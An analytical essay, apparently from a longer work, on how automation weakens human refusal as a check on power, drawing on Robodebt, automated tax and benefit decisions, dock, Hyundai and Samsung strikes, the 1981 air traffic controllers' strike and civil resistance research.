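| Invented case, per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
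|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due by law | A$500 | A$0 |
| Earnings assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on those earnings | A$50 | not claimed |
| Supposed overpayment | A$450 | A$0 |

This person was paid correctly all year but receives a demand for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435. Someone who had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and declared none of it would owe the same A$5,850, and the two cases can't be told apart from the yearly total. Austaxpolicy points out that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

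The department had reason to know this. In 2014 it found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those officers worked out by hand, according to a government summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department also knew from a 2015 pilot that about 60% of people didn't respond. Many had stopped claiming years earlier and moved house. It deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to push people online.

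After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating or notifying these debts.

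### The officials who objected

Many officials saw the problem, the first of them before the scheme existed. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists many of them. In November 2014 David Mason, a policy official in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, called the proposal flawed because the law required fortnightly assessment. The department's lawyers gave similar advice. In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, another official there, told Human Services that his department didn't support a plan that was inaccurate and probably unlawful.

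Human Services responded by removing the word "averaging" from the proposal. The version that went to Cabinet promised no change in how officials assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments prepared the proposal.

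Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained to her supervisor in early 2016 that she and her colleagues were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act". A year later she wrote directly to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but the inquiry found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Taylor retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times.

Her first complaint came before the online system started, which counts against the idea that software alone removed the human check. Officers were still handling the cases, but under instructions that let unconfirmed tax data count as proof of a debt. They had lost much of their discretion before the work was automated, and most of them seem to have done as they were told.

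The online system still limited what an objection could achieve. If every compliance officer had refused to work in 2014, these reviews would have produced no new debts. By late 2016, the letter would go out even if Taylor refused to touch the file. She could only try to persuade her superiors, who had promised savings that depended on averaging. The package containing Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A taskforce later found that 12 officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell's breaches included creating a culture that kept people from raising problems properly.

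Outside checks failed as well. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Social Services first withheld its legal advice from 2014 and then gave reasons to discount it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Wilson had herself objected to averaging in 2015. The Ombudsman's report concluded that the system followed the law, and ministers cited it against their critics for years.

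The tax office had stronger leverage, since the scheme couldn't run without its data. In July 2017 one of its directors asked Human Services to stop using the data until it gave assurances about how the data would be used, but averaging continued for another two years. An appeals tribunal ruled for several people because averaging could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those cases and kept using averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level.

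### How the courts ended it

In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice. He said in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled with Amato and agreed to a court declaration to that effect. In November it announced it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and other recipients began a class action the same day.

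The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.751 billion in debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Nobody has gone to prison. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four of the six people referred to it. It did not refer the other two, Withnell and Wilson, to prosecutors because key admissions they made to it can't be used in a criminal trial.

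Robodebt supports the fear that automation can remove a restraint on government, because a compliance officer who had seen a payslip would have stopped most of these debts within days. It is also evidence that people can still refuse after such automation, since judges, lawyers and recipients ended the scheme, though this took more than three years from its full launch. By July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two suicides that families had linked to the scheme. Ending it also depended on the government obeying its courts. A ruler who had already packed the Federal Court could have continued the scheme.

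Automation may even have made the legal challenge more effective. Because the software made the same mistake every time, one court declaration undermined all the debts calculated by averaging. If hundreds of officers had each made different careless mistakes, their victims would probably have needed separate appeals.

The scheme also needed far more people than its designers had planned. The online part worked so badly that Human Services hired many temporary employees, and from 2018 agency workers, to handle enquiries. These workers could be replaced quickly, so they had much less leverage than the officers who had once controlled the files.

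### The case for taking discretion away

The old Dutch grants office is a good argument against letting officials keep all their old discretion, even after Robodebt. Officials there decided that a girl should get less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Software would have ignored both facts. Bovens and Zouridis think that computers have come close to perfecting the application of the law, though they worry about who controls the designers.

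Taking officials out of a process can also reduce corruption. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2020) studied a reform of India's rural employment programme that replaced advance payments to local officials with payments triggered by electronic invoices. Spending fell by 24% in the trial while employment rose slightly, so theft had probably accounted for much of the difference. Officials' personal wealth fell by 14%. But payments to workers took longer, which is a serious problem for people paid by the day.

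An official who can make an exception for a desperate family can also sell exceptions. Agencies could keep more of the benefit than the harm by letting officials stop or delay a decision that hurts someone, but not add a penalty outside the rules. Someone could still bribe an official to cancel a tax debt, so the office would need to log every exception and have another official check a sample. This would prevent the decision about the sewing and still let Taylor stop a false debt.

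Robodebt does not show that automated benefit decisions must be unfair. A system that obtained the fortnightly pay figures and then applied the law would have been more consistent than the compliance officers, and might also have found some underpayments.

### Staff cuts and AI at the American tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency that Walters once ran, started 2025 with about 102,000 employees and ended it with about 74,000. Many left under a government-wide resignation offer, which the administration made before anyone had shown that software could do their jobs. In May the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that AI would help keep tax collection up. By August the agency was planning to ask some of those who had accepted the offer to come back.

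Axios reported in November that the IRS was introducing AI agents from the software company Salesforce in three offices, including the one that hears appeals. Salesforce said the agents would not make final decisions. There seems to be no public count of their mistakes. The agency's backlogs are also hard to interpret. Erin Collins, who represents taxpayers' interests inside the IRS, reported in June 2025 that victims of identity theft were waiting about 20 months for the agency to resolve their cases, but they had waited even longer the year before, when the agency was still hiring.

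The fall in staff is therefore weak evidence that the IRS needs people less, and its attempt to get some of them back suggests that it still needs them. Older, simpler software has done more to remove officials from decisions. The IRS audits many low-income workers' tax credits by post. According to its manual, a program can open such an audit, send the letters and close it with little or no work by an examiner unless the taxpayer replies. Taxpayers who miss the letters can lose the credit without anyone having looked at their case.

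People still have to read the replies. During the pandemic the IRS sent automatic demands to taxpayers whose replies sat unopened in its mailrooms, and in February 2022 it suspended more than a dozen kinds of letter for this reason. If the staff who read replies refused to work, the software could keep sending demands, but nobody would correct the wrong ones. Taxpayers would bear most of the loss at first, so a walkout would put less pressure on the government than the number of workers involved suggests. Automating demands before corrections therefore weakens officials' leverage even if none of them lose their jobs.

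In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, repeated part of the Robodebt mistake. It suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country for good. Thousands hadn't, and some had come home by a route the records missed. HMRC had compared the results with payroll data in a pilot, then dropped that check when it expanded the scheme. It restored the check after journalists and members of parliament took up the families' cases.

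### Decisions that no official could refuse

A measure for this kind of change should count the decisions in which nobody could have stepped in:

share without refusal = adverse decisions that no official could refuse ÷ all adverse decisions

An adverse decision takes something from a person or denies a request. The count excludes grants and approvals, since a computer that quickly approves a pension poses little threat to anyone. An official could refuse to carry out such an adverse decision only if he had the time to examine the case, the information to spot a mistake and the authority to stop it.

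The measure would have given an early warning about Robodebt. The share was close to zero while officers investigated each file. By January 2017 it was probably very high, since averaging had produced debts for 76% of the people in the online system. A published monthly figure would have jumped within weeks of the full launch, three years before the government abandoned the scheme.

In early 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, changed the scheme so that officials had to complete a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. A count of cases handled without a person would then have fallen to zero, although averaging was still unlawful. The Australian Government, responding to the inquiry, gave figures of 220,439 reviews under the first online version and 928,751 under the two that followed. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after the change.

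The measure also leaves out an agency's dependence on the technicians who could stop all its decisions at once. As with police figures, serious decisions need a separate count. Otherwise, the many small penalties for late filing would obscure the decisions that take away a family's income.

### When a signature counts as review

Tudge's manual step illustrates a wider problem with rules that depend on whether a person took part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with safeguards. An agency that wants to avoid the rule altogether could simply have a clerk approve each result.

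European regulators anticipated that human review of automated decisions could become a token gesture, and their guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. But a person who receives a refusal sees only that somebody signed it, so they can't tell nominal review from real review.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid responsibility for automated decisions, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had turned down a woman after seeing her score, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. If that were right, both organisations might have avoided answering for an automated decision, because SCHUFA had no power to decide and the lender had a person involved.

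The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges sensibly considered how lenders used the scores, not just the formal division of work. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that nearly always follows another department's risk score, unless a law authorises the arrangement. But the court set no threshold for "strongly", and an organisation could try to avoid the ruling by having its staff depart from the score in a few minor cases.

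Many officials who can overrule a computer almost never do. In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Researchers attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. In the Netherlands, officials reviewed childcare benefit claims flagged by a risk model, but Amnesty International found that they weren't told why the model had flagged each claim. The childcare benefits scandal ruined thousands of families even though officials had handled their files.

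### Minutes per case and planted errors

The easiest way to check on a reviewer is to measure the time spent on each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Public agencies could publish their own time per case, using data their case-handling software probably already records. They should report the median for adverse decisions, since a few long cases can raise an average.

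The share of decisions that reviewers overrule is also useful, but only alongside the system's error rate. In these three invented offices, reviewers overrule the system only when it is wrong.

| Invented office | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Decisions the system gets wrong | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Decisions that reviewers overrule | 1.5% | 1.5% | 15% |
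| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 75% | 7.5% | 75% |

Reviewers in North and South overrule the software at the same rate, but North has good software and careful reviewers, while South's reviewers miss more than nine in ten errors. West's reviewers overrule the software ten times as often as North's because West's software is worse. An agency can learn its error rate by having independent officials redo a random sample of cases from the original evidence, as Human Services did in 2014 when it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated manually. The agency would also have to publish the result, which Human Services did not do.

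All these figures can be gamed. Reviewers can leave a file open without reading it, and managers can set a quota for overruling. Tests with planted errors are harder to cheat. Airports already use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage to check whether screeners notice them. A benefits agency could add fictitious cases with known mistakes to its reviewers' queues and publish the share they caught.

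Reviewers who catch an error need the power to act on it. Taylor understood exactly what was wrong with the debts but couldn't stop them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. But feedback leaves the decision with the managers. A stronger system would automatically suspend an adverse decision whenever a reviewer objects, until someone outside the reviewer's chain of command has looked at the case, and the agency would publish how often managers prevail. It should also report what happens to the careers of the reviewers who object most often.

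## Strikes at ports and other automated workplaces

A strike by a whole workforce puts the refusal test into practice, because it is harder to ignore than a single official's objection. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers stopped work at 36 ports on the US East and Gulf coasts, in their union's first such strike since 1977, according to Transport Topics' *Businesses Weigh Fallout From Dockworkers Strike*. They went back three days later with the promise of a 62% pay rise over six years. Few groups of workers could get that much, for reasons economists had mostly worked out long before anyone automated a port.

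### Why some workers can win a strike

In 1890 Alfred Marshall considered what would happen if one building trade, the plasterers, went on strike. They could raise their wages a lot if nobody could build a decent house without plaster, if people wanted houses enough to pay more for them, and if plastering was a small part of the cost. It would also help if the other trades accepted less money to keep the work going. John Hicks refined the argument in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), and the results became known as the Marshall-Hicks rules of derived demand, "derived" because a builder wants plasterers only while customers want houses.

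If everything else the employer buys has a fixed price, the first three rules fit into one formula:

percentage of jobs lost for each 1% rise in wages = (1 − s) × r + s × c

Here s is these workers' wages as a share of costs, r is how readily the employer replaces them when they become more expensive, and c is how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises. If s is 40%, r is 0.5 and c is 1.5, a 10% wage rise eliminates 9% of the workers' jobs. If s is only 9% and r is 0.1, with c unchanged, the same rise eliminates just over 2%.

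Hicks added a correction that matters for automation. A small share of costs protects workers only if customers respond to prices more strongly than the employer responds to wages (c is larger than r). If r were 2 in the example, cutting the workers' share from 40% to 9% would raise the job loss from 18% to nearly 20%.

These rules describe how many jobs are lost when pay rises. A strike's effect also depends on how much the stoppage costs the employer, as in this invented example of a container terminal.

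| Invented terminal | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 500 | 60 |
| Yearly pay per worker | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Wages as a share of costs | 40% | 9% |
| First-year cost of a 20% pay rise | $10 million | $1.8 million |
| Loss per day of a stoppage | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Days of stoppage that cost as much as the rise | 20 | 3.6 |

The 440 people who lost their jobs have no leverage left. The remaining 60 can cost their employer more than the pay rise by striking for four days, while the old workforce needed almost three weeks. But if the 60 operate cranes from an office, and the company can move their work to another office within two days, a strike would cost it only $1 million. That is less than the pay rise, so the company could afford to refuse.

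### The dock strike of October 2024

The dockers met most of Marshall's conditions. Their employers had no spare workforce to run the cranes, and wages were small compared with the value of the cargo. The top hourly wage will have risen by $24 by the contract's last year. If 45,000 people each work 2,000 hours a year, the raise would cost about $2.2 billion annually. Bradley, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the ports' trade at over $2.1 billion a day, so the full raise would equal about 0.3% of the value of the goods.

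Customers had some alternatives, at least for a while. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Will U.S. port worker strikes negatively impact the economic outlook?* noted that a modest amount of cargo had shifted to the West Coast before the strike and cited an estimate that 70% of retailers had stocked up. The damage would therefore have grown with time. SupplyChainBrain's *Port Strike Set to Hit U.S. Economy Hard in Coming Days* reported that Moody's Analytics expected losses of $500 million a day at first and up to $2 billion a day after several weeks.

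Forecasts of the strike's cost varied widely. The Conference Board's *Port Workers Strike Could Cost Economy $540 Million Per Day* gave one of the lower figures. The financial news service MNI compared it with daily estimates of $650 million to $1.1 billion from Oxford Economics and $3.8 to $4.5 billion from JPMorgan, whose top figure was about eight times the Conference Board's. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that a week's strike would cost the dockers and their employers $2.1 billion, as Fortune (2024) reported. Bradley gave the same figure for the value of a single day's trade, which is much more than the loss from holding it up, because most delayed containers still arrive.

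The figures for the whole economy don't measure what the employers stood to lose. The strike pushed up shipping prices, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, so the shipping lines on the employers' side could have recovered some of their losses. Importers had no such compensation, and they put pressure on the government. President Biden could have asked a court to suspend the strike for 80 days under a 1947 law, but he declined and publicly urged the employers to offer more. The dockers might have had much less bargaining power under a different president.

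### What the contract says about machines

The October deal settled pay but left automation for later, and the union was ready to strike again on 15 January 2025. The two sides reached agreement about a week before then. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract.

The *Master Contract* of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents the employers, runs until 30 September 2030. The top hourly rate rose immediately from $39 to $45, reached $54 in October 2026 and will reach $63 in October 2029. New dockers now start at $30 and need four years to reach the top rate.

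The Maritime Executive quotes the union's president, Harold Daggett, as claiming "full protections against automation". The contract gives strong protection at the waterside by banning remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. Any replacement crane drivers would therefore have to come to the port in person. The contract also bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, but it defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so a machine that needed a person to press a button occasionally might fall outside the ban.

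Employers may add remotely operated cranes in the yard, where containers wait for ships and trucks. A union operator must control the cranes' movements when they serve a ship or a truck. The terminal must have at least one operator per crane while it is serving both, but staffing when it is serving only ships is open to local negotiation. These rules preserve jobs and ensure that a walkout by union members would still stop the cranes.

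The union can delay other new technology but cannot veto it permanently. An employer must give notice and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The process should take about seven months plus the hearing. If an employer breaks the rules and won't admit it, the union may withhold labour, despite the contract's general no-strike clause.

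The dockers used their leverage to slow its decline, which is probably the best use they could have made of it. But the protections expire in 2030, so employers have six years to plan for operating without them.

### How automated terminals run during stoppages

There is little evidence from automated ports, and most of it comes from individual disputes. China has some of the most automated terminals in the world but doesn't allow independent unions, so these terminals have never faced a large organised strike. Rotterdam is a more useful case because it has both strong unions and terminals with driverless vehicles and remotely operated cranes.

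In October 2025 a few hundred lashers in Rotterdam stopped work for several days. Lashers fasten containers to ships with steel rods, a job that port companies have found hard to automate. Nearly all loading and unloading of container ships stopped, including at the automated terminals, which had removed many other jobs but still needed lashers.

Stoppages can also spread because other workers refuse to cross a picket line. In 2012 a union unit of about 800 office clerks closed 10 of the 14 container terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach for eight days, mainly because thousands of dockers supported them. The terminals could probably have moved containers without the clerks, at least for a time. So a terminal that closes during a strike may depend on the strikers or on other workers who sympathise with them.

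Other automated industries have kept running during strikes. When American telephone workers struck in 1983, most calls still went through, because customers dialled them and machines connected them. In 2015 a strike by about 7,000 workers affected 12 oil refineries with roughly a fifth of US refining capacity. Managers and replacement workers kept all but one running, and the one that shut down was already partly closed for maintenance. Refineries employ many supervisors who know the controls, while a port's office staff can't lash containers to a ship. Automation seems to weaken a strike most when managers can do the remaining work.

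### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

The American government defeated the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike with little automation. The controllers, federal employees who could not legally strike, walked out on 3 August. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then fired more than 11,000 who did not. Supervisors, about 900 military controllers, and the controllers who had refused to strike took over the work.

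McLure (1986), in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities*, told Congress that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 13,200 fully qualified controllers before the strike and about 3,400 after it, and that it cut air traffic by about 20%. The cuts at the busiest airports were much deeper in the first days. Overall, roughly a quarter of the qualified controllers, with a good deal of help, handled about four-fifths of the traffic. The FAA lifted the last special limits in December 1983, 28 months after the walkout.

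Replacing the strikers' skills took much longer. Controllers had needed four to five years to qualify fully, and the government roughly halved that time by waiving a promotion rule. About half of the trainees failed or withdrew. By September 1985 there were still only 8,300 fully qualified controllers. *Aviation Safety*, a report from Congress's auditors at the GAO, put the number at 10,800 in September 1990, about 2,400 fewer than before the strike.

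Part of the burden fell on the remaining staff. At the New York Center, which handles flights between airports, controllers worked over 60,000 hours of overtime in the 1984 financial year. An earlier report with the same title, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986), cites the Flight Safety Foundation's conclusion that the system was less safe than before the strike, a decline that traffic figures alone would not have shown. Most controllers still rated the system's safety as adequate or better.

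The FAA kept planes flying during the controllers' strike because it had other trained people, it thought it had been employing too many controllers, and the government was willing to accept delays. It did not expect the first major labour-saving features of its new computer system until at least the early 1990s. If planes kept flying through a similar strike today, observers could easily mistake that for evidence that AI had made the strikers unnecessary.

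The controllers had most of the advantages on Marshall's list. Very few people could do their job, and their pay was a tiny part of ticket prices. They seem to have overlooked how much the government would spend to avoid giving in. An airline that lost a fifth of its flights might have settled within weeks, but Reagan had political reasons to hold out and the law on his side.

### Robots at Hyundai and automated plants at Samsung

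The clearest recent dispute about robots took place at Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker that owns the robot developer Boston Dynamics. In January 2026 Hyundai presented Atlas, a humanoid robot that it plans to use at its factory in Georgia from 2028 and later elsewhere. The union responded that "not a single robot" could enter the production floor without its agreement (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*). It calculated that covering one job around the clock took three workers and cost 300 million won a year (about $200,000), while a robot, once bought, would need only maintenance. By June the union was preparing to threaten a strike to win job protection (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

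Hyundai Motor's union struck for 60 hours, including 21 August, its first full-day strike in ten years. The strikes stopped production for about 120 hours across two shifts, and Hyundai made around 55,200 fewer vehicles as a result, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). That is 460 an hour, close to the normal rate for factories that make about 1.8 million cars a year. Either the factories made almost nothing during the strikes, or whoever made the estimate multiplied the hours by the normal rate.

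Hyundai's workers gained a good deal of money but little control over robots. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* reports that the union valued the package at 40.84 million won per member and that Hyundai promised to hire 500 technical workers by 2028. On robots, the company agreed to share information about new projects. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) reports that it also agreed to more talks about jobs when it rolls out new businesses. This is very weak protection compared with the dockers' bans and staffing minimums.

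Part of the explanation may be that Hyundai can build cars elsewhere, while a port on the American East Coast can't move to another country. Hyundai plans to expand its Georgia factory from 300,000 cars a year to 500,000 by 2028, and the Korean union can't stop that factory by walking out. If the Korean workers' leverage falls over the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much is due to robots and how much to the Georgia factory.

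In May 2026, the union at Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, planned for about 50,500 workers to strike for 18 days over bonuses. Tom Hsu, an analyst at TrendForce, expected memory production to stay at full capacity because the plants were so automated, according to ARY News' *Union calls strike at South Korea chip giant Samsung Electronics* (2026).

Executives, a court and investors all behaved as if the strike would hurt. Samsung executives reportedly warned that customers might refuse chips made during the strike because nobody could guarantee their quality. A court ordered the union to keep safety work and the protection of materials at normal levels or face fines of 100 million won a day. ARY News' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026) reports that Samsung's shares then rose by as much as 6.7%, against 1.4% for the Korean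 market. The company was worth about $1 trillion, so the difference was roughly $50 billion at its peak. Investors apparently thought the workers could do serious damage, although the shares may have risen partly for other reasons.

The eventual deal gave some chip workers bonuses up to 100 times those of smartphone staff, and about 18,000 members left the union over it, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). The AI boom had made memory chips extremely profitable, which probably explains more of this gap than automation does. But the dispute shows how a union can split when some members have much more leverage than others.

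### Why strike counts mislead

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) counts stoppages that involve at least 1,000 workers and last at least one shift. There were 30 in 2025, involving 306,800 workers, compared with a yearly average of 17.8 since 2006. The highest yearly count on record was 470, in 1952, and the lowest was 5, in 2009. The figures include lockouts, in which the employer stops the work.

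The number of American workers who go on strike each year fluctuates too much to show whether automation is making workers dispensable. It rose from 25,300 in 2017 to 485,200 in 2018, largely because teachers struck in several states, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025*. It had fallen to 27,000 by 2020.

Different ways of counting can also give opposite trends. The number of workers in major stoppages rose by 13% in 2025, but Becker's *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up* (2026) reports that a university project that includes smaller disputes found a drop of nearly 16% in the number of stoppages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *More work stoppages in state and local government than private industry* (2026) shows that major stoppages fell from 21 to 13 in private industry and rose from 10 to 17 in state and local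 government. The private stoppages lasted longer, with 10.6 working days lost per worker, compared with 3.1 in government. Manufacturing, where people might look first for the effects of robots, accounted for only 2% of the workers involved.

Changes in the law and in union membership also affect strikes. Hyundai's first full-day strike in a decade came five months after a South Korean law limited companies' damages claims against strikers and allowed strikes over more kinds of management decisions. In the United States, union membership has fallen from about 20% of employees in 1983 to about 10%. Strikes are more common when jobs are plentiful, because strikers can find other work and employers have orders to fill. The record low of 2009 came during a deep recession.

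Even a statistician who could adjust for all this would face a deeper problem, which Hicks pointed out. A strike costs both sides money, so if both can predict how it will end, they should agree on that result beforehand. Economists call this the Hicks paradox. At Hyundai, the average worker earned about 100 million won a year and probably lost some 3 million won in pay by striking for 60 hours. If both sides had foreseen in May the deal they reached in August, the workers could have kept that pay and Hyundai could have built 55,200 more cars.

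Hicks thought most strikes came from faulty negotiation, although he also saw that a union might strike occasionally to keep its threat believable. Later economists put more weight on private information. An employer knows better than the union how long it can hold out, and has a reason to exaggerate, so a strike may be the union's only way to find out.

Powerful workers may therefore rarely strike. The East and Gulf Coast dockers went 47 years without a coast-wide strike, though few people would say they lacked leverage in that time. Their threat to strike again in January 2025 helped to win the automation clauses but wasn't included in the official count of strikes. Neither was the threat by OpenAI's staff to resign in 2023.

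Automation could make strikes more common for a while. If managers believe that a terminal can run without its staff and the union disagrees, it may take a strike to settle the question. Once both sides know the answer, strikes should become rare again, whether or not the workers proved essential.

### Output maintained and replacement time

It is more useful to measure what happens during the strikes that do take place. The first measure is the share of normal output that continues:

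output maintained = output during the stoppage ÷ normal output over the same period

The second is replacement time.

| Stoppage | Output maintained | Time to restore the work without the strikers |
|---|---|---|
| American docks, 2024 | almost none of the container traffic | unknown, because the strike ended after 3 days |
| Hyundai, 2026 | apparently almost none during strike hours | unknown |
| American refineries, 2015 | almost all | hours or days at most plants |
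| Air traffic control, 1981 | about 80% | 28 months for traffic, over 9 years for qualified staff |

A short strike can show how much output stops, but it gives little evidence of how long replacing the workers would take. The air traffic controllers' strike shows why both matter. If the FAA eased its limits steadily over the 28 months, the total loss was about 2.8 months of normal traffic. If it had grounded every plane until it had trained new controllers, the loss would have been at least two years of traffic.

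If output was maintained during a strike, readers need to know who did the work. If managers kept a refinery running by working twelve-hour shifts, the company still depends on people, but different ones. It also matters what they neglected, such as maintenance, training or safety checks, and whether the company was selling from stock. A factory with a month's supply in stock could fill all its orders during a two-week strike while producing nothing.

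Court orders can also distort the measure. If Samsung's plants had run normally during a strike, that would have been partly because the court had ordered some workers to stay. The most informative test would be a long stoppage in which managers did no extra work and no court required anyone to turn up, but no sensible company would agree to that. The nearest practical substitute is to record how many hours each automated line runs on an ordinary night shift without anyone touching it.

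### Bluffs about robots and losses

Employers can benefit from automation before it works, so a company in wage talks has a reason to make its robots look as capable as possible. Hyundai showed its Atlas robot to investors and the press two years before it planned to put the robots to work. The company may well meet its schedule, but the union had to bargain in 2026 without knowing whether it would.

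Orders, building permits and training contracts are better evidence than a demonstration, because they cost money. The dockers' contract provides a stronger check, because the union can demand that an outside auditor, chosen by both sides, verify that new technology performs as the employer claimed. If the audit finds that the employer broke the rules, the employer pays $10,000 a day. That might deter a small terminal, but it would be a minor expense for a large one.

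Estimates of a strike's losses depend on who gives them and whom they want to persuade. A union normally wants the losses to look large, while an employer wants to show it can hold out. These roles can reverse when a government or court might intervene. At Samsung, management warned of serious damage, while the union argued that earlier maintenance shutdowns had not been disastrous. The US Chamber of Commerce likewise quoted the full value of a day's trade when it wanted the government to intervene in the dock dispute.

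Estimates of Hyundai's losses from the strike depend heavily on the method. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) reports that industry sources put lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won, while the company estimated more than 1 trillion. The higher figure is about 42 million won ($30,000) per car, roughly the full price. It therefore doesn't subtract any production that Hyundai made up later, or the cost of the parts and materials it didn't use. Hyundai's lost profit would have been much smaller than either figure. A better account would give the number of cars lost during the strike, the number made up through overtime in the next three months, and the profit on the rest.

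## Mass protest and the loyalty of security forces

In late September 2000, about 7,500 miners at Serbia's Kolubara coalfield stopped work because President Slobodan Milošević would not admit that he had lost an election. Their coal fuelled around half of the country's electricity. Police came to reopen the mine but made little effort, and when a huge crowd converged on Belgrade on 5 October, most officers there didn't shoot. Milošević conceded the next day. The strike deprived his government of labour it needed, but he might have survived the power cuts if his police had obeyed him.

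### How a crowd can bring down a government

The American political scientist Gene Sharp gave the best-known account of such events in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a ruler's authority, money, skilled staff and ability to punish all depend on other people's obedience. People obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, and any of these can change. Sharp listed 198 methods of protest and noncooperation, from displaying symbols to setting up a rival government.

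Withdrawing labour and taxes usually takes time to hurt a government. Tax refusal is also difficult where employers deduct income tax from wages, and it hardly matters to a ruler funded by oil. Protest can work faster by splitting the elite. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) gives the example of white business owners in South Africa, many of whom came to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. Defection, when soldiers or police refuse a ruler's orders or join the other side, works fastest.

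Sharp's critics think he made this sound too easy. In Persuasion's *Protests Are Not Emotional Support Groups*, two writers who grew up in Putin's Russia argue that the peaceful revolutions of the early 2000s succeeded where governments were already weak. Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, couldn't pay his police, so they had little reason to protect him. This is a fair criticism of the protest manuals, but it fits Sharp's theory quite well, since a ruler who can't pay his police has failed to secure their cooperation.

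The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung argued that a ruler may not need anything from the people who are protesting, particularly if he wants their land and not their labour. They then have no direct leverage over him and must persuade others who can in turn persuade the soldiers he does need. Galtung called this the great chain of nonviolence. Unemployed students can bring down a president in this way, even though a strike by them would have no effect. If machines replaced the soldiers, there would be no one at the end of the chain to persuade.

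### Counting campaigns and successes

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the result. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

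Chenoweth's 2020 update covers 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had ended. Overall success rates barely changed, at 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones, but the more recent nonviolent campaigns did much worse.

| Nonviolent campaigns | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
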